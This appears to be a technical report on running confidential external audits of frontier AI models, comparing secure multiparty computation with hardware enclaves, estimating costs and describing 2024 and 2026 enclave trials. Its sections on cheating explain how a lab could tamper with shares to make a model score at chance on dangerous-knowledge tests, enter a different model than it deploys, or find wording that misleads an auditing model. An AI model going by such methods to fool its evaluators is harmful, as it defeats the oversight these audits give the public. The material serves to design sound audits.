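Attention needs much more data in long texts. Ma and colleagues measured Sigma on BERT-Base with 128 and 512 tokens. If one part of the data grows with the length of the text and the rest with its square, their measurements imply about 150 bytes per attention score. Kimi K2.5 computes attention 64 times in parallel in each layer, so each new token needs 3,840 scores over 60 layers, or about 0.6 megabytes, for every earlier token. That comes to 3 gigabytes per new token after 5,000 tokens and 117 gigabytes after 200,000.

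### The auditor's copy of the model

Before the first question, the lab has to send the auditor the weights in masked form. Each masked weight takes 8 bytes, so a trillion weights come to 8 terabytes, which would take about 18 hours to send at one gigabit per second or 45 minutes at 24 gigabits per second (calculated). The parties can reuse the masked weights for every question, as long as each question has new masks. If the lab changes the model during the audit, they have to start again.

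Secret sharing also makes a model take up much more memory. Kimi K3 stores most of its weights in about 4 bits each, so the whole model takes up around 1.5 terabytes and fits in a single server with eight Nvidia B300 chips, which Moonshot AI's page lists as compatible. Each share has to look random, so it needs all 64 bits however few the original weight used. Each side's shares would therefore take up 22 terabytes and fill about ten such servers. The auditor would have to rent or buy these, and the lab would need the same number. For a model with a trillion weights, each side would need about four.

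The chips also have to be fast enough, although the network would remain the main constraint. In Rajore and colleagues' run, computing took at most 6 seconds per passage, or about 0.06 seconds per token, on one H100. Multiplying every token by all of a trillion weights would take about 150 times as long, or 9 seconds per token. A hundred H100s on each side, about as many as are needed to hold the weights, would cut this to a tenth of a second if they shared the work perfectly. A thousand questions of 200 tokens each would then take about five hours of computing (extrapolated).

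### Verdicts for the four workloads

The next table applies these estimates to the four reference workloads, assuming 200 tokens for each question in the first three. Each agent run has 200 steps, as in the earlier example, so its text grows to 400,000 tokens. Each waiting time is a range, with the FSS estimate first and the binary conversion estimate second, at an RTT of 70 milliseconds. The data figures are for FSS. Every number except the deadlines is extrapolated.

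| Workload | Waiting | Data | Sending at 1 Gbit/s | Sending at 24 Gbit/s | Deadline | Verdict at 24 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 3–15 minutes | 0.6 PB | 56 days | 2.3 days | 3 days | Just possible with FSS |
| Free text | 18 hours–4 days | 0.95 PB | 88 days | 3.7 days | 2 weeks | Possible |
| Long reasoning | 18–102 days | 12 PB | 3 years | 47 days | 4 weeks | Not possible |
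| Agent tasks | 6 months–2.8 years | 48,000 PB | 12,000 years | 500 years | 10 weeks | Not possible |

The parties would spend little time waiting during the multiple-choice test, but it still has the tighter schedule of the two audits that would finish in time. They have only three days, including set-up, to process 200,000 tokens of questions and get 1,000 answer letters back. If the auditor asked 200 questions instead of 1,000, sending the data would take 11 hours, but the score would be less precise.

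The free-text test has more time to spare. Even with binary conversion, which sends roughly twice as much data, it would take about 11 of its 14 days.

The table leaves out the size of the FSS keys. They would take up about 7 gigabytes per token in short texts, or 1.4 petabytes for the multiple-choice test. The dealer could deliver them to each site before the test on about 50 hard drives of 30 terabytes. Long reasoning would need more than 100 petabytes of keys, or several thousand drives. Binary conversion needs far less preparation, but it would miss the multiple-choice deadline on this link by more than a day.

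At Amazon's price of $0.02 per gigabyte, sending the online data would cost about $12,000 for the multiple-choice test, $19,000 for free text, $240,000 for long reasoning and nearly $1 billion for the agent tasks.

### What would change the verdicts

The following table shows the total days spent waiting and sending when one or two conditions change. The baseline is FSS with a 70-millisecond RTT and a 24-gigabit-per-second link. The rows with drafting assume that a public model's drafts let each pass yield three tokens but double the data per answer token. All figures are extrapolated and assume that both sides have enough chips.

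| Conditions | Multiple choice (limit 3) | Free text (limit 14) | Long reasoning (limit 28) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.3 | 4.4 | 66 |
| RTT of 250 ms | 2.3 | 6.3 | 113 |
| RTT of 1 ms | 2.3 | 3.7 | 47 |
| Binary conversion (210 rounds per layer) | 4.6 | 11 | about 200 |
| 1 Gbit/s | 56 | 89 | over 1,100 |
| 400 Gbit/s | 0.1 | 1.0 | 21 |
| Drafting | 2.3 | 6.4 | 99 |
| Drafting and 400 Gbit/s | 0.1 | 0.6 | 12 |
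| RTT of 1 ms and 400 Gbit/s | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3 |

For the two short-answer tests, bandwidth matters far more than distance. An auditor in Seoul could test a lab in Stockholm almost as quickly as one nearby if the link were fast enough. To finish on time, the multiple-choice test needs at least 19 gigabits per second and the free-text test needs about 7. Over an ordinary one-gigabit-per-second business connection, both would miss their deadlines by weeks.

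A different model design could also reverse these two verdicts. Kimi K3 has more layers than the reference model and more than twice as many experts, and its experts are wider. By the same method, it would send about 15 gigabytes per token instead of 3. The multiple-choice test would then take about 12 days on the baseline link, and free text about 19. Both would still finish in time at 400 gigabits per second, the speed of the fast WAN in Huang and colleagues' study.

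Improvements to the protocol have been too small to change much. Ma and colleagues reduced Sigma's online data by 9 to 16%, but fitting long reasoning into four weeks on the baseline link would require a reduction of about 80%.

A faster link helps more with long reasoning. At 400 gigabits per second, the test would take 21 days, but the longer softmax tournaments would raise this to about 27 days, leaving no time for set-up or for reading the answers. The auditor would therefore also need drafting or a machine closer to the lab. On the baseline link, drafting alone makes the test slower, because sending the extra data takes more time than is saved by waiting for fewer rounds.

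Cutting the number of long-reasoning questions from 200 to 100 would also shorten the audit, to about 24 days on the baseline link with an RTT of 1 millisecond.

Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) would avoid nearly all the waiting on the network and most of the data transfer. *Cachemir* (Yu, Xiong and Chen, 2026) reports a measured time of less than 100 seconds per output token for Llama-3-8B on a graphics card. Sigma would spend about 85 seconds per token waiting on the network for a model with the same number of layers, so over a long distance FHE is competitive for a single question. But although a batch of questions can share rounds of communication under secret sharing, each question needs its own computing under FHE. Two hundred questions would need roughly 200 times as much computing, and a frontier model would need several times more per token, even if the audit revealed which experts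 the model used.

Several changes could reduce the waiting in the agent tests. With FSS, 100,000 tokens in sequence would fit into ten weeks if the RTT fell from 70 to 26 milliseconds, if each pass yielded 2.7 tokens, or if a layer took 14 rounds instead of 38. These figures leave out the extra rounds for long texts. The matrix products alone take six rounds per layer, or 29 days in total at 70 milliseconds, so even a protocol with no rounds for the nonlinear steps would need almost half the available time.

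None of this reduces the amount of data to be sent. A single run with full attention in every layer would send 48 petabytes, which takes 11 days at 400 gigabits per second. With the auditor's machine 100 kilometres from the lab, the two sides could finish about six such runs in ten weeks. Sending the data for the thousand runs would take 30 years, or about eight years if only a quarter of the layers used full attention, as in Kimi K3.

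## What stops the lab or the auditor from cheating?

Nearly all the running times so far come from systems that protect only against semi-honest parties, who snoop but follow the protocol. Newer systems such as *EncFormer* and *DegreeSpar* (2026) still make this assumption. *CRISP* (Fang, Zheng and Gu, 2026) cites the common defence that companies hosting models will behave because their reputation depends on it. This defence is weak in an audit, because the lab has a strong interest in the result and some forms of cheating leave no trace.

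A lab that wants to pass could enter a better-behaved model than the one it deploys, or tamper with the numbers during the run. The auditor could also tamper with the run to learn the weights, or choose questions whose answers help it copy the model. A trustworthy audit has to guarantee that both sides followed the protocol, that the lab entered the model it deploys, and that the results reveal no more than the two sides agreed. MPC with malicious security, which protects against parties that deviate from the protocol in any way, provides only the first guarantee.

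### Tampering with shares

In the earlier example, the lab held 201 and the auditor held 60 as shares of the number 5. If the lab adds 10 to its share, the hidden number becomes 15. The lab has raised the number by exactly 10 without learning what it is, and the auditor doesn't notice because its own share is unchanged.

A lab could make a model look less capable by altering its shares. After the last layer, the parties hold shares of a score for every token. The lab can make the model answer "A" by adding a large number to its share of the score for "A". If the lab picks a letter at random for each four-option question, the model will score about 25% on a test of dangerous knowledge, regardless of its real ability.

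The lab could also read the auditor's questions. *Conan* (Chen, Li et al., 2025) describes an attack on systems that use garbled circuits for the nonlinear steps. The circuit should give the lab each result minus a random number that only the auditor knows. But the lab prepares the circuit, so it can supply the label for 0 in place of every bit of the random number. The lab then sees the layer's values unmasked, and can correct the final result so that the auditor still gets the right answer.

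Some forms of oblivious transfer have a similar weakness. The receiver sends two public keys and should know the secret key for only one of them, so it can decrypt only one of the sender's two messages. A dishonest receiver can generate both key pairs itself and read both messages. According to Chen and colleagues, a server can use this to learn hidden values in CrypTFlow2 and Cheetah.

The model's weights are just as exposed to a dishonest client. Fang and colleagues cite earlier work in which such a client recovered all of a model's weights with far fewer queries than an attacker who sees only the answers would need. The client can influence a layer's input by changing its shares after the previous layer. Once it knows enough of a layer's inputs and outputs, it can find the weights by linear regression. When Fang and colleagues tried this regression on one layer of a small image-recognition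 network, the mean squared error was below 0.0001.

### Authenticated shares

To detect tampering, the parties attach a message authentication code (MAC) to every hidden number. *SecDVA* (Wang, Yang et al., 2026), a system for valuing private datasets, uses the standard version, in which the MAC of x is x × Δ. The key Δ is a random number that the parties also hold in shares, so neither knows it.

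The example below works modulo 101, where 101 wraps around to 0.

| Number | Value | Lab's share | Auditor's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 5 | 70 | 36 |
| Δ (key) | 9 | 40 | 70 |
| MAC of x | 45 | 80 | 66 |

Suppose the lab adds 1 to its share of x, so that the parties open 6 instead of 5. To check the number, each party multiplies 6 by its share of Δ and subtracts the result from its share of the MAC. The lab gets 80 − 240, which wraps to 42, and the auditor gets 66 − 420, which wraps to 50. The two results would add up to 0 if the number were genuine, but they add up to 92, so the auditor stops the run.

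To hide the change, the lab would have to add exactly 9 to its share of the MAC, which means guessing Δ. The chance of guessing correctly is 1 in 101 in this example, but SecDVA uses 64-bit keys, so a guess practically never succeeds. Both parties must also commit to their results before revealing them. Otherwise, whoever goes second could choose a number that makes the sum 0.

The MACs stay valid throughout the computation. When the parties add two hidden numbers, they add the MACs too, and if their Beaver triples carry MACs, the products also have valid MACs. The checks need few extra rounds because the parties can postpone them and combine many into one, but they must finish checking before they reveal any output.

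### The cost of malicious security

*Mosformer* (Cheng, Xia and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest measurements, comparing the same system with and without its protection against malicious parties. The system uses three parties and assumes that at most one cheats. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (2026) gives a second comparison, for two parties using general-purpose software. The task was to verify that small changes to an image would not change a digit-recognition network's answer.

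| Test | Semi-honest | Malicious | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base, online time at 40 ms latency | 93 s | 226 s | 2.4× |
| BERT-Base, online data | 1.15 GB | 4.60 GB | 4.0× |
| BERT-Base, offline data | 40 GB | 67 GB | 1.7× |
| GPT-2, online time at 40 ms latency | 65 s | 175 s | 2.7× |
| GPT-2, online data | 0.45 GB | 3.07 GB | 6.8× |
| Robustness check, online time | 183 s | 586 s | 3.2× |
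| Robustness check, data | 1.26 TB | 10.88 TB | 8.6× |

The last two rows probably overstate what a specialised system would need. A semi-honest program built on function secret sharing (FSS) ran the same robustness check in 4.3 seconds using 113 megabytes, so most of the 10.88 terabytes comes from the general-purpose software.

Cheng and colleagues call maliciously secure transformer inference between just two parties an open challenge. The fastest alternatives rely on a dealer that both sides trust to follow the protocol. Gupta, Chandran and colleagues (2025), in *SHARK*, built such a system on FSS, and two 2026 systems improve on it:

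- For a million sign tests, Shark took 9.3 seconds and 3.1 gigabytes, while Wang and colleagues' system took 1.8 seconds and 2.2 gigabytes. On a small vision transformer, their system took 44% of the time and sent 87% of the data of a more precise version of Shark that they wrote themselves.
- Zeng, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LightShark*, report running 1.5 to 2.7 times as fast as Shark, with two-thirds less communication for BERT-Base.

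Some of Shark's speed comes from rough approximations. On inputs between −10 and 10, Wang and colleagues measured an average error of 2.37 in Shark's GELU, compared with 0.0013 in their own.

These comparisons are between maliciously secure systems, so they don't show the overhead relative to a semi-honest one such as Sigma. Wang and colleagues' complexity formulas suggest that this overhead can be modest. For table lookups, Shark needs about twice as many AES calls as the best semi-honest method, while their system needs about as many as that method. However, their system's shares take up 128 bits instead of 64, which alone would roughly double the data the parties exchange when they open values.

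Doubling the data would be enough to make the multiple-choice test miss its three-day deadline, which it met in the earlier estimate. On a link of 24 gigabits per second, the test would take 4.6 days. The free-text audit would still finish on time, taking about 8 of its 14 days.

The increases that Cheng and colleagues measured for BERT-Base would be worse. Data increased fourfold in their test, and waiting seems to have roughly doubled, judging by the time left after subtracting computation and data transfer. With these increases, free text would take about 16 days and multiple choice about 9, so both would be late. At 400 gigabits per second, both would still finish within three days. All of these figures are extrapolated.

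Malicious security also doesn't force anyone to finish. A lab that expected a bad result could keep breaking off the run and blame the network. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) therefore requires that an audit identify whoever caused it to stop. Protocols that can do this are slower, so the paper's design runs a faster one first and switches only if that one aborts. Commitments ensure that the parties use the same inputs the second time.

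### Checking which model the lab entered

A lab can follow every step of the protocol and still cheat by using the wrong weights. Chen and colleagues point out that general-purpose maliciously secure protocols do not verify that a server is using the model it claims to use.

A cryptographic commitment fixes a value without revealing it. The lab would publish a commitment to its weights when it releases the model, and the parties would later check that the weights entered in the audit match it. This can offer partial protection against the lab substituting a different model for the audit.

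The obvious commitment is a hash, a short fingerprint of the data, but checking one on secret shares is slow. Wang and colleagues report that the circuit for SHA-256, a common hash function, has a depth of 1,607. If each level takes one round of communication, running the circuit once would take almost two minutes with a round-trip time (RTT) of 70 milliseconds.

Arc, the system that Lycklama and colleagues built, uses a polynomial instead. Suppose a model has only three weights, 5, 7 and 2, and the arithmetic again wraps at 101. The lab turns them into

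g(B) = 5B + 7B² + 2B³

and publishes a short commitment to g. The check then has three steps:

1. The lab enters its weights into the protocol as shares.
2. The parties pick a random point, for example B = 3. Each multiplies its shares of the weights by 3, 9 and 27 and adds up the results, which takes no communication. Together they get 15 + 63 + 54 = 132, which wraps to 31.
3. The lab proves that the committed polynomial also equals 31 at that point.

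If the lab had entered 3 instead of 2 as the last weight, the parties would have got 58, and the lab could not have produced a valid proof. In practice, they also add a random mask to both sides so that the result reveals nothing about the weights. Two different polynomials can agree at no more points than there are weights, and Arc chooses from so many points that a false match is practically impossible even for a trillion weights.

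Lycklama and colleagues tested Arc with three parties on a local network, including on a version of BERT with 85 million weights. Training it on 2,500 examples under semi-honest MPC took 5.4 days, and Arc's checks added 11 minutes. Hash-based checks would have added 1.1 days, and an older method that commits to each number separately would have added 16 weeks.

For a single run of a trained model, the overhead ranged from a few seconds for small models to a few minutes for BERT, at least ten times as long as the run itself. However, the parties can store the checked shares of the weights and reuse them for later questions. If the time grew in proportion to the number of weights, a model with a trillion weights would take weeks on the same hardware, so the lab and the auditor would have to spread the work over many machines.

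Wang and colleagues' check took 2.09 milliseconds for 32 megabytes of data on a local network, compared with 119 seconds for an earlier system based on SHA-256. If the time grows in proportion to the data, checking a trillion 64-bit weights (8 terabytes) would take about nine minutes with the new method and almost a year with the old one. If the new check runs once per model version, it would add almost no time to the audit.

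### Is it the model that customers use?

A commitment shows that the lab entered the weights it committed to, but the lab could commit to one model and serve another. *From Models to Services* calls the missing property service integrity. For every question, the complete answers that customers receive must have nearly the same probabilities as those from the promised model. The paper also finds that customers can't adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against a provider unless the provider cooperates.

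In Arc, each customer gets a receipt of about 720 bytes, containing signatures and commitments that tie an answer to the question, the model and the training data. If someone disputes the answer months later, the parties can run an audit on exactly those inputs. But if the lab runs the model outside MPC, it also has to prove that the committed model produced the answer.

A zero-knowledge proof can show that running the committed weights on a given question produces a given answer, without revealing anything else. The lab has to know the question to construct the proof, so this method cannot replace MPC for the auditor's private test. It suits ordinary customers' questions, which the lab sees anyway. The auditor could open an ordinary account, ask harmless questions and demand proofs for some of the answers.

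Such proofs take a lot of computation for language models because of the nonlinear layers. Chen and colleagues report that an exponential, division or inverse square root takes between 3,000 and 11,000 multiplication gates in a circuit that works on single bits. If a GELU takes about as many, the roughly 7 million exponentials and GELUs in one pass of BERT-Base would need 21 to 77 billion gates. Lookup tables can avoid much of this computation, but a model that writes text needs a proof covering every token.

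Systems that combine these proofs with MPC have been timed on much smaller models. Conan has the server commit to its model and prove the model's accuracy on test data that the client chooses. It then runs the committed model on the client's private input. For two small image-recognition networks, the commitment and the proof for one test image took less than 75 seconds. Over a WAN with a 40-millisecond delay, a private run took 11 seconds for the smaller network and 76 seconds for the larger. Conan protects only against a dishonest server, but an audit also has to protect the lab from a dishonest auditor.

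*P4Bench* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, ICML 2026) proposes publishing the questions and keeping only the answers private. The lab submits a zero-knowledge proof that its answer is correct, rather than a proof about the model, and anyone can verify it without learning the answer. The questions are logic puzzles and a number-theory problem called the discrete logarithm, where checking an answer is much easier than finding one.

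This keeps the proofs practical, and published questions don't reveal the answers. But a proof that an answer is correct does not show which model produced it, or whether the lab used a model at all. The method also cannot test for dangerous capabilities with questions that are dangerous to publish.

A statistical check would take fewer resources. The auditor could ask the deployed model and the model in the secure run the same harmless questions and compare the answers. If one refused 10% of 200 questions and the other refused 30%, the difference would be about five standard errors, too large to be chance. The lab could not recognise the questions in the secure run, so it would be hard for it to make the model behave well only on those. Small differences would need many more questions to detect, though, and filters around the deployed model could cause differences even if the weights were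 the same. Hardware that attests which model it is running could also help.

### What the results reveal

MPC hides everything except the agreed output, so the parties still have to agree on a safe output. Chen and colleagues note that attacks to reconstruct a model from its answers are outside the scope of all such protocols. Lycklama and colleagues warn that an audit's result can leak information and that the system must reject invalid requests.

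The amount of information depends heavily on what the auditor receives. For a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the upper limits are roughly:

| Output | Most information it can carry |
|---|---|
| Total score on 1,000 questions | 10 bits |
| 1,000 answers with four options each | 250 bytes |
| 200,000 tokens of text | 375 kilobytes |
| All token probabilities for that text, at 2 bytes each | 12.8 gigabytes |

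A trillion weights at 4 bits each take up 500 gigabytes, so the text of a free-text audit could contain only a tiny fraction of them. But an auditor could copy some of the model's abilities without the weights. Li, Guan and colleagues needed only about a million tokens of output to train their small draft model, and the long-reasoning audit would produce two million.

The lab could limit the number of questions and the length of the answers, and withhold the model's output probabilities. For multiple choice, the parties could also compare each answer with a hidden answer key and reveal only the total score. This hides individual results only if the lab also limits the number of runs, because an auditor who repeated the test with one question removed could work out from the two scores whether the model had answered that question correctly.

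Scoring free text in secret would require running a second model under MPC as a grader. The auditor would also lose the transcripts it needs to check whether the model cheated. Revealing the text but not the probabilities seems a reasonable compromise, because the lab already shows text to its customers.

The architecture usually stays visible too, because both parties must perform the same sequence of operations on matrices of known size. *DegreeSpar* warns that shortcuts can also leak information about the input. If the parties choose which calculations to skip based on the input, the number or position of the skipped calculations may reveal something about it. Ma and colleagues treat even the weights as public unless they state otherwise, so an auditor should check what a published system hides before relying on its speed.

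### Questions the lab cannot see

Because the auditor's questions are hidden, the lab can't tell whether the auditor is running the agreed test or asking for help with a cyberattack.

A neutral body, such as a regulator, could inspect the questions in advance and sign a commitment to them. The protocol would then accept only questions that match the commitment. Lycklama and colleagues describe existing schemes in which a regulator signs a commitment to a model, and the same idea should work for test questions. The auditor would have to show its questions to one more organisation, but not to the lab.

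This doesn't work for red-teaming or agent tests, where the auditor writes each message after seeing the last reply. The parties could instead run a small classifier on the hidden messages and reveal only whether each one is on an agreed topic. If the classifier were the size of BERT-Base, Sigma would send roughly 1.7 terabytes to check a thousand 200-token questions, less than 1% of the data sent in the multiple-choice audit. But the classifier would sometimes fail to distinguish an agreed question about weapons from an unauthorised one.

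The auditor could also commit to every message it sends and later reveal a random sample to the lab. If the lab chose the sample after the run, the auditor could not know in advance which messages would stay hidden. But the auditor could not safely reuse the revealed questions.

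## How do hardware enclaves compare?

MPC never puts the lab's weights or the auditor's questions in readable form on a machine that the other side controls. A secure enclave puts both on the same machine and relies on the hardware to stop everyone, including the machine's operator, from reading them. The model runs at close to its normal speed in an enclave. If that speed is 50 tokens per second and the enclave slows it by 7%, an agent that writes 100,000 tokens would finish in about 36 minutes. Over a 70-millisecond link, MPC would need at least six months for the same run.

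Distance adds little time to an audit in an enclave, because the auditor sends its questions once and gets the answers back. If an agent's tools ran on the auditor's machine, 200 steps would add 200 round trips, or 14 seconds in total.

### How an enclave audit works

Intel and AMD build enclave features into server processors, and Nvidia builds them into graphics chips such as the H100. When an enclave starts, the processor creates a new key and encrypts the enclave's memory with it. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* adds that not even the operating system's kernel can read this memory, and that debugging tools do not work inside the enclave.

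Encryption alone would not reassure an auditor who can't tell whether the machine at the other end is an enclave at all. The hardware therefore also provides attestation, a signed report of the software it is running. Trask and colleagues describe the process:

1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, from which the chip derives a signing key. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate, so anyone can check that a signature comes from a genuine chip.
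2. As the machine starts, each layer of software computes a hash of the next layer before handing over control. The hashes together cover everything from the firmware to the program that runs the test.
3. The auditor sends a random number. The enclave returns a signed report that contains the hashes, the random number (which proves that the report is new) and a public key for an encrypted connection.
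4. The auditor compares the hashes with those of the software it expects, which it can compute by building that software from the published source code. It sends its questions only if they all match. The lab makes the same check before sending its weights.

Attestation proves which program is running, but not that it is safe. Gloria Z (2026) points out in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that a program can leak confidential data by sending it to another server, without breaking the hardware's encryption. Both sides therefore need to read the code before they approve it, but the lab's code for running its model may contain trade secrets.

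Trask and colleagues' solution lets each side black out parts of its code. The enclave checks that the hidden parts call only functions on an approved list, none of which can send data out. For example, a hidden line could multiply two matrices but not open a network connection.

In the full procedure, either party can rent the enclave, and the renter can switch the machine off but has no other privileges. The two parties can first exchange mock versions of the model and the test so that each can write code that works with the other's. They then upload their code, weights and questions through encrypted connections. The enclave runs nothing until both parties have approved the code, and it releases the results only to the recipients they agreed on.

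Checking which model the lab entered is also easier than under MPC. The weights are readable inside the enclave, so the approved program can compute an ordinary hash of them and compare it with one the lab published earlier. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a prototype on Amazon's Nitro enclaves that signs benchmark results and posts them in a public registry for users to check. To prove that customers get the same model, the lab would have to serve it from an enclave too.

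### Trials in 2024 and 2026

In 2024, Anthropic and AISI (then the AI Safety Institute) worked on the first trial with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops PySyft, a program for running approved code on another organisation's private data. The trial used no real secrets, as GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's model and five rows of a public set of biology questions for AISI's test. The enclave combined an AMD processor with an Nvidia H100 in Microsoft's cloud.

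Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, say the evaluation took under two hours once the model and data were in place. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, who organised it, report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that writing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Transferring the files, running the model and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. Anthropic could read AISI's evaluation code, and the evaluator could see the model's architecture, so the trial hid only the weights and the questions.

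Two years later, Google DeepMind supplied a real secret, a Gemini Flash-Lite model. On 27 August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced tests of the model on questions that Google could not see. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested the model first, followed by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

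AVERI's prompts came from MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops benchmarks. They belonged to a reserve that no model had ever processed, and covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. AVERI staff encrypted the prompts, decrypted the answers and graded them. Singapore's institute brought its own private prompts, meant to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

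In their joint technical report, Trask and colleagues identify the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. It ran in Google's cloud on a single H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory, alongside an Intel processor. They put the slowdown below 5%, but this figure comes from a 2023 Nvidia post, not from the trial. They do not report how many prompts the testers used, how long the run took or how the model scored. The trial is therefore good evidence that organisations with real secrets can agree to use an enclave, but it provides little evidence about speed.

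Trask and colleagues consider the main bottleneck to be legal agreements and code review now, rather than hardware. A faster enclave would not have shortened those steps, and an MPC audit would also need many of them.

Three weaknesses in the set-up meant that AVERI had to trust Google more than the design intends:

- Gemini uses proprietary layers that don't exist in any open-source library, and replacing them would have been too much work. AVERI could not inspect all the code or check it against the approved list, and accepted this.
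- Outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system and get identical hashes, because Google's build process takes private signing keys as inputs. The source code is open, and Google publishes the expected hashes.
- Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

According to Trask and colleagues, an enclave's guarantee holds unless the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer collude. That is less reassuring here because Google was both the cloud provider and the lab being audited, so it had the most to gain from reading the prompts. Nothing suggests that Google read them, but a stricter audit would run in another company's cloud and use an independent service to verify the report.

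The model in the trial was also much smaller than the largest ones. Kimi K3's weights take up nearly 20 times the memory of the chip used there. A model of that size needs several graphics chips, and sometimes several servers, that exchange data over encrypted links. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warn that the timing of messages between chips could reveal something about the model, a risk that researchers would have to study before using large clusters.

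### Reading the model's internals

An enclave can give an auditor information about a model's internals as well as its answers. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argue in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* that some risks show up only in these internals, but *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that outsiders still have very limited access to them. Under MPC, the activations exist only as shares, and the parties need an extra computation for every signal they want to extract. Inside an enclave, any approved program can read the activations directly from memory.

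The program still must not release them all, because that would give away the weights too. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, presented at ICML 2026, proposes an architecture to address this. The model and the test run in an enclave, a standard interface lets the auditor's tools measure the internals without touching the raw weights, and a controlled exit limits how much information leaves. The design offers three arrangements of who hosts and controls what, so a lab can choose one it accepts. The paper describes the enclave hardware as ready for production and the interface as still needing to be built and tested.

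Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has demonstrated part of such a system. It ran GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion weights, in an enclave with eight Nvidia H200 chips, and attached vllm-lens, a tool from AISI that copies out activations as each layer runs. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) report the results in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, on behalf of Tinfoil, which provided the enclave and sells such services. The enclave slowed the model by 6.7% in normal use and by 33.4% with the tool attached.

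They also give full timings for what appears to be a different model:

| Set-up | Without enclave | With enclave | Added by the enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11% |
| One instruction at a time, no tool | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33% |
| One instruction at a time, with the tool | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38% |

The middle row shows where the extra time comes from. Normally, the processor records the hundreds of operations needed for one token and has the graphics chip replay them with a single instruction. The tool cannot read anything during a replay, so the processor has to send every operation separately. In an enclave, each one crosses an encrypted connection, while the calculations inside the graphics chip run at full speed. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest recording most layers as usual and sending operations separately only for the layers the auditor wants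 to read.

The tool slows the model far more than the enclave does. Without encryption, attaching the tool made the run take 3.5 times as long as normal, and adding the enclave raised that to 4.9 times. At that rate, writing 100,000 tokens would take about 2.7 hours, well within every audit deadline.

These figures need more independent checks. Tinfoil (2026) found almost no earlier public measurements for several graphics chips working together, and none for Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. The software around the enclave also adds some time. For a Llama model with 8 billion weights, *OpenPcc* (2026) reports that its checks and secure connections added a single-digit percentage to the time for each request, on top of the hardware's overhead. OpenMined's *Enabling Better AI Audits with Privacy‑Enhancing Technologies* (2026) announced a November session that gives an overhead of 5 to 7%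 for a model with 744 billion weights and includes a proposal for a European pilot.

### An auditor in a box

The program inside the enclave could also be a language model that does some of the auditor's reading. One such proposal, known as an "auditor in a box", has a working prototype. Both sides agree on a plan that fixes the data, prompts, code and permitted output. An open-weight model then reads the private data inside the enclave and might release only a yes or a no. For example, the two sides could use it to check whether a lab's training records contain customers' private messages.

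MPC is poorly suited to this kind of reading. At the speed Sigma reached for Llama2-7B on its WAN, reading 100,000 tokens of records in 128-token pieces would take more than three days, compared with seconds or minutes in an enclave.

The lab might still deceive the model that reads its records. Because the model is open-weight, the lab could practise on its own copy until it found wording that made the model overlook a problem. The lab also chooses which records go into the enclave, and the enclave can't detect missing ones. An auditor who visits the lab regularly could check that the records come straight from its working systems. The model will also make mistakes even when the lab doesn't try to deceive it, so the proposal includes an appeal, in which the lab submits more evidence for the model to read inside the same enclave.

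### What can go wrong with the hardware

Everyone who uses an enclave has to trust its manufacturer. If the secrets in a chip leak, or the manufacturer mishandles the keys behind its certificates, attestation no longer proves anything. The lowest layers of the processor's software are also closed-source, so no outsider can rebuild them and compare the hashes. Trask and colleagues see a partial safeguard: these layers are the same for every customer, which makes it hard for an operator to target one victim.

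Researchers who use enclaves often accept this openly. Hazy Research, a Stanford group, built a private chat system on Nvidia and AMD hardware and summed up its assumption as "in Jensen and Lisa We Trust", after the two companies' chief executives. The group's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) says the demonstration also required trust in closed software from Microsoft's cloud. Gloria Z thinks the biggest problem with enclaves is that the hardware is difficult to audit. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are American companies, so the problem would be worse if, say, a Chinese auditor had to test an American model.

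Physical attacks are a more immediate concern for an audit. In October 2025, university researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could attach inexpensive equipment to its memory and extract secret keys from enclaves on current Intel and AMD processors. The keys from Intel processors included attestation keys, which would let an attacker pass off an unprotected machine as a genuine enclave. Intel and AMD replied that their enclaves are not designed to withstand physical attacks.

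That reply may satisfy a bank that rents servers from a large cloud company, because the company has little reason to tamper with its own machines. But in an audit, whoever controls the building might be able to read the other side's secrets, as with MPC machines housed in one building. Using a neutral data centre would mean trusting its operator.

An enclave can also leak information without being broken into. Gloria Z notes that memory encryption hides the data but not the pattern in which the processor reads and writes it. *Challenging the Boundaries of CC*, a test of cloud GPU enclaves by the security company CENSUS, concludes that the surrounding systems need more work before they can offer consistent, verifiable trust at scale.

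### What each method asks one to trust

The next table compares an enclave with MPC, both with and without a dealer.

| | Enclave | MPC without a dealer | MPC with a dealer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The questions stay secret if | the chips are sound, nobody tampers with the server, and the approved code has no leaks | the auditor's own machine is secure and the cryptography holds | the same, and the dealer does not help the lab |
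| The weights stay secret if | the same conditions hold | the lab's own machine is secure and the cryptography holds | the same, and the dealer does not help the auditor |
| A party that breaks the rules | has to defeat the hardware or get bad code approved | can succeed unless the protocol has malicious security | can succeed unless the protocol has malicious security |
| A successful break-in at one machine exposes | both secrets | that side's own secrets | that side's own secrets |

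The last row is the main argument for MPC. Each side can also write its own software, as long as both programs follow the same protocol, so a mistake in one need not expose the other side's secrets. In an enclave, one program handles both sides' secrets, so a single flaw in that program or the chip could reveal them all.

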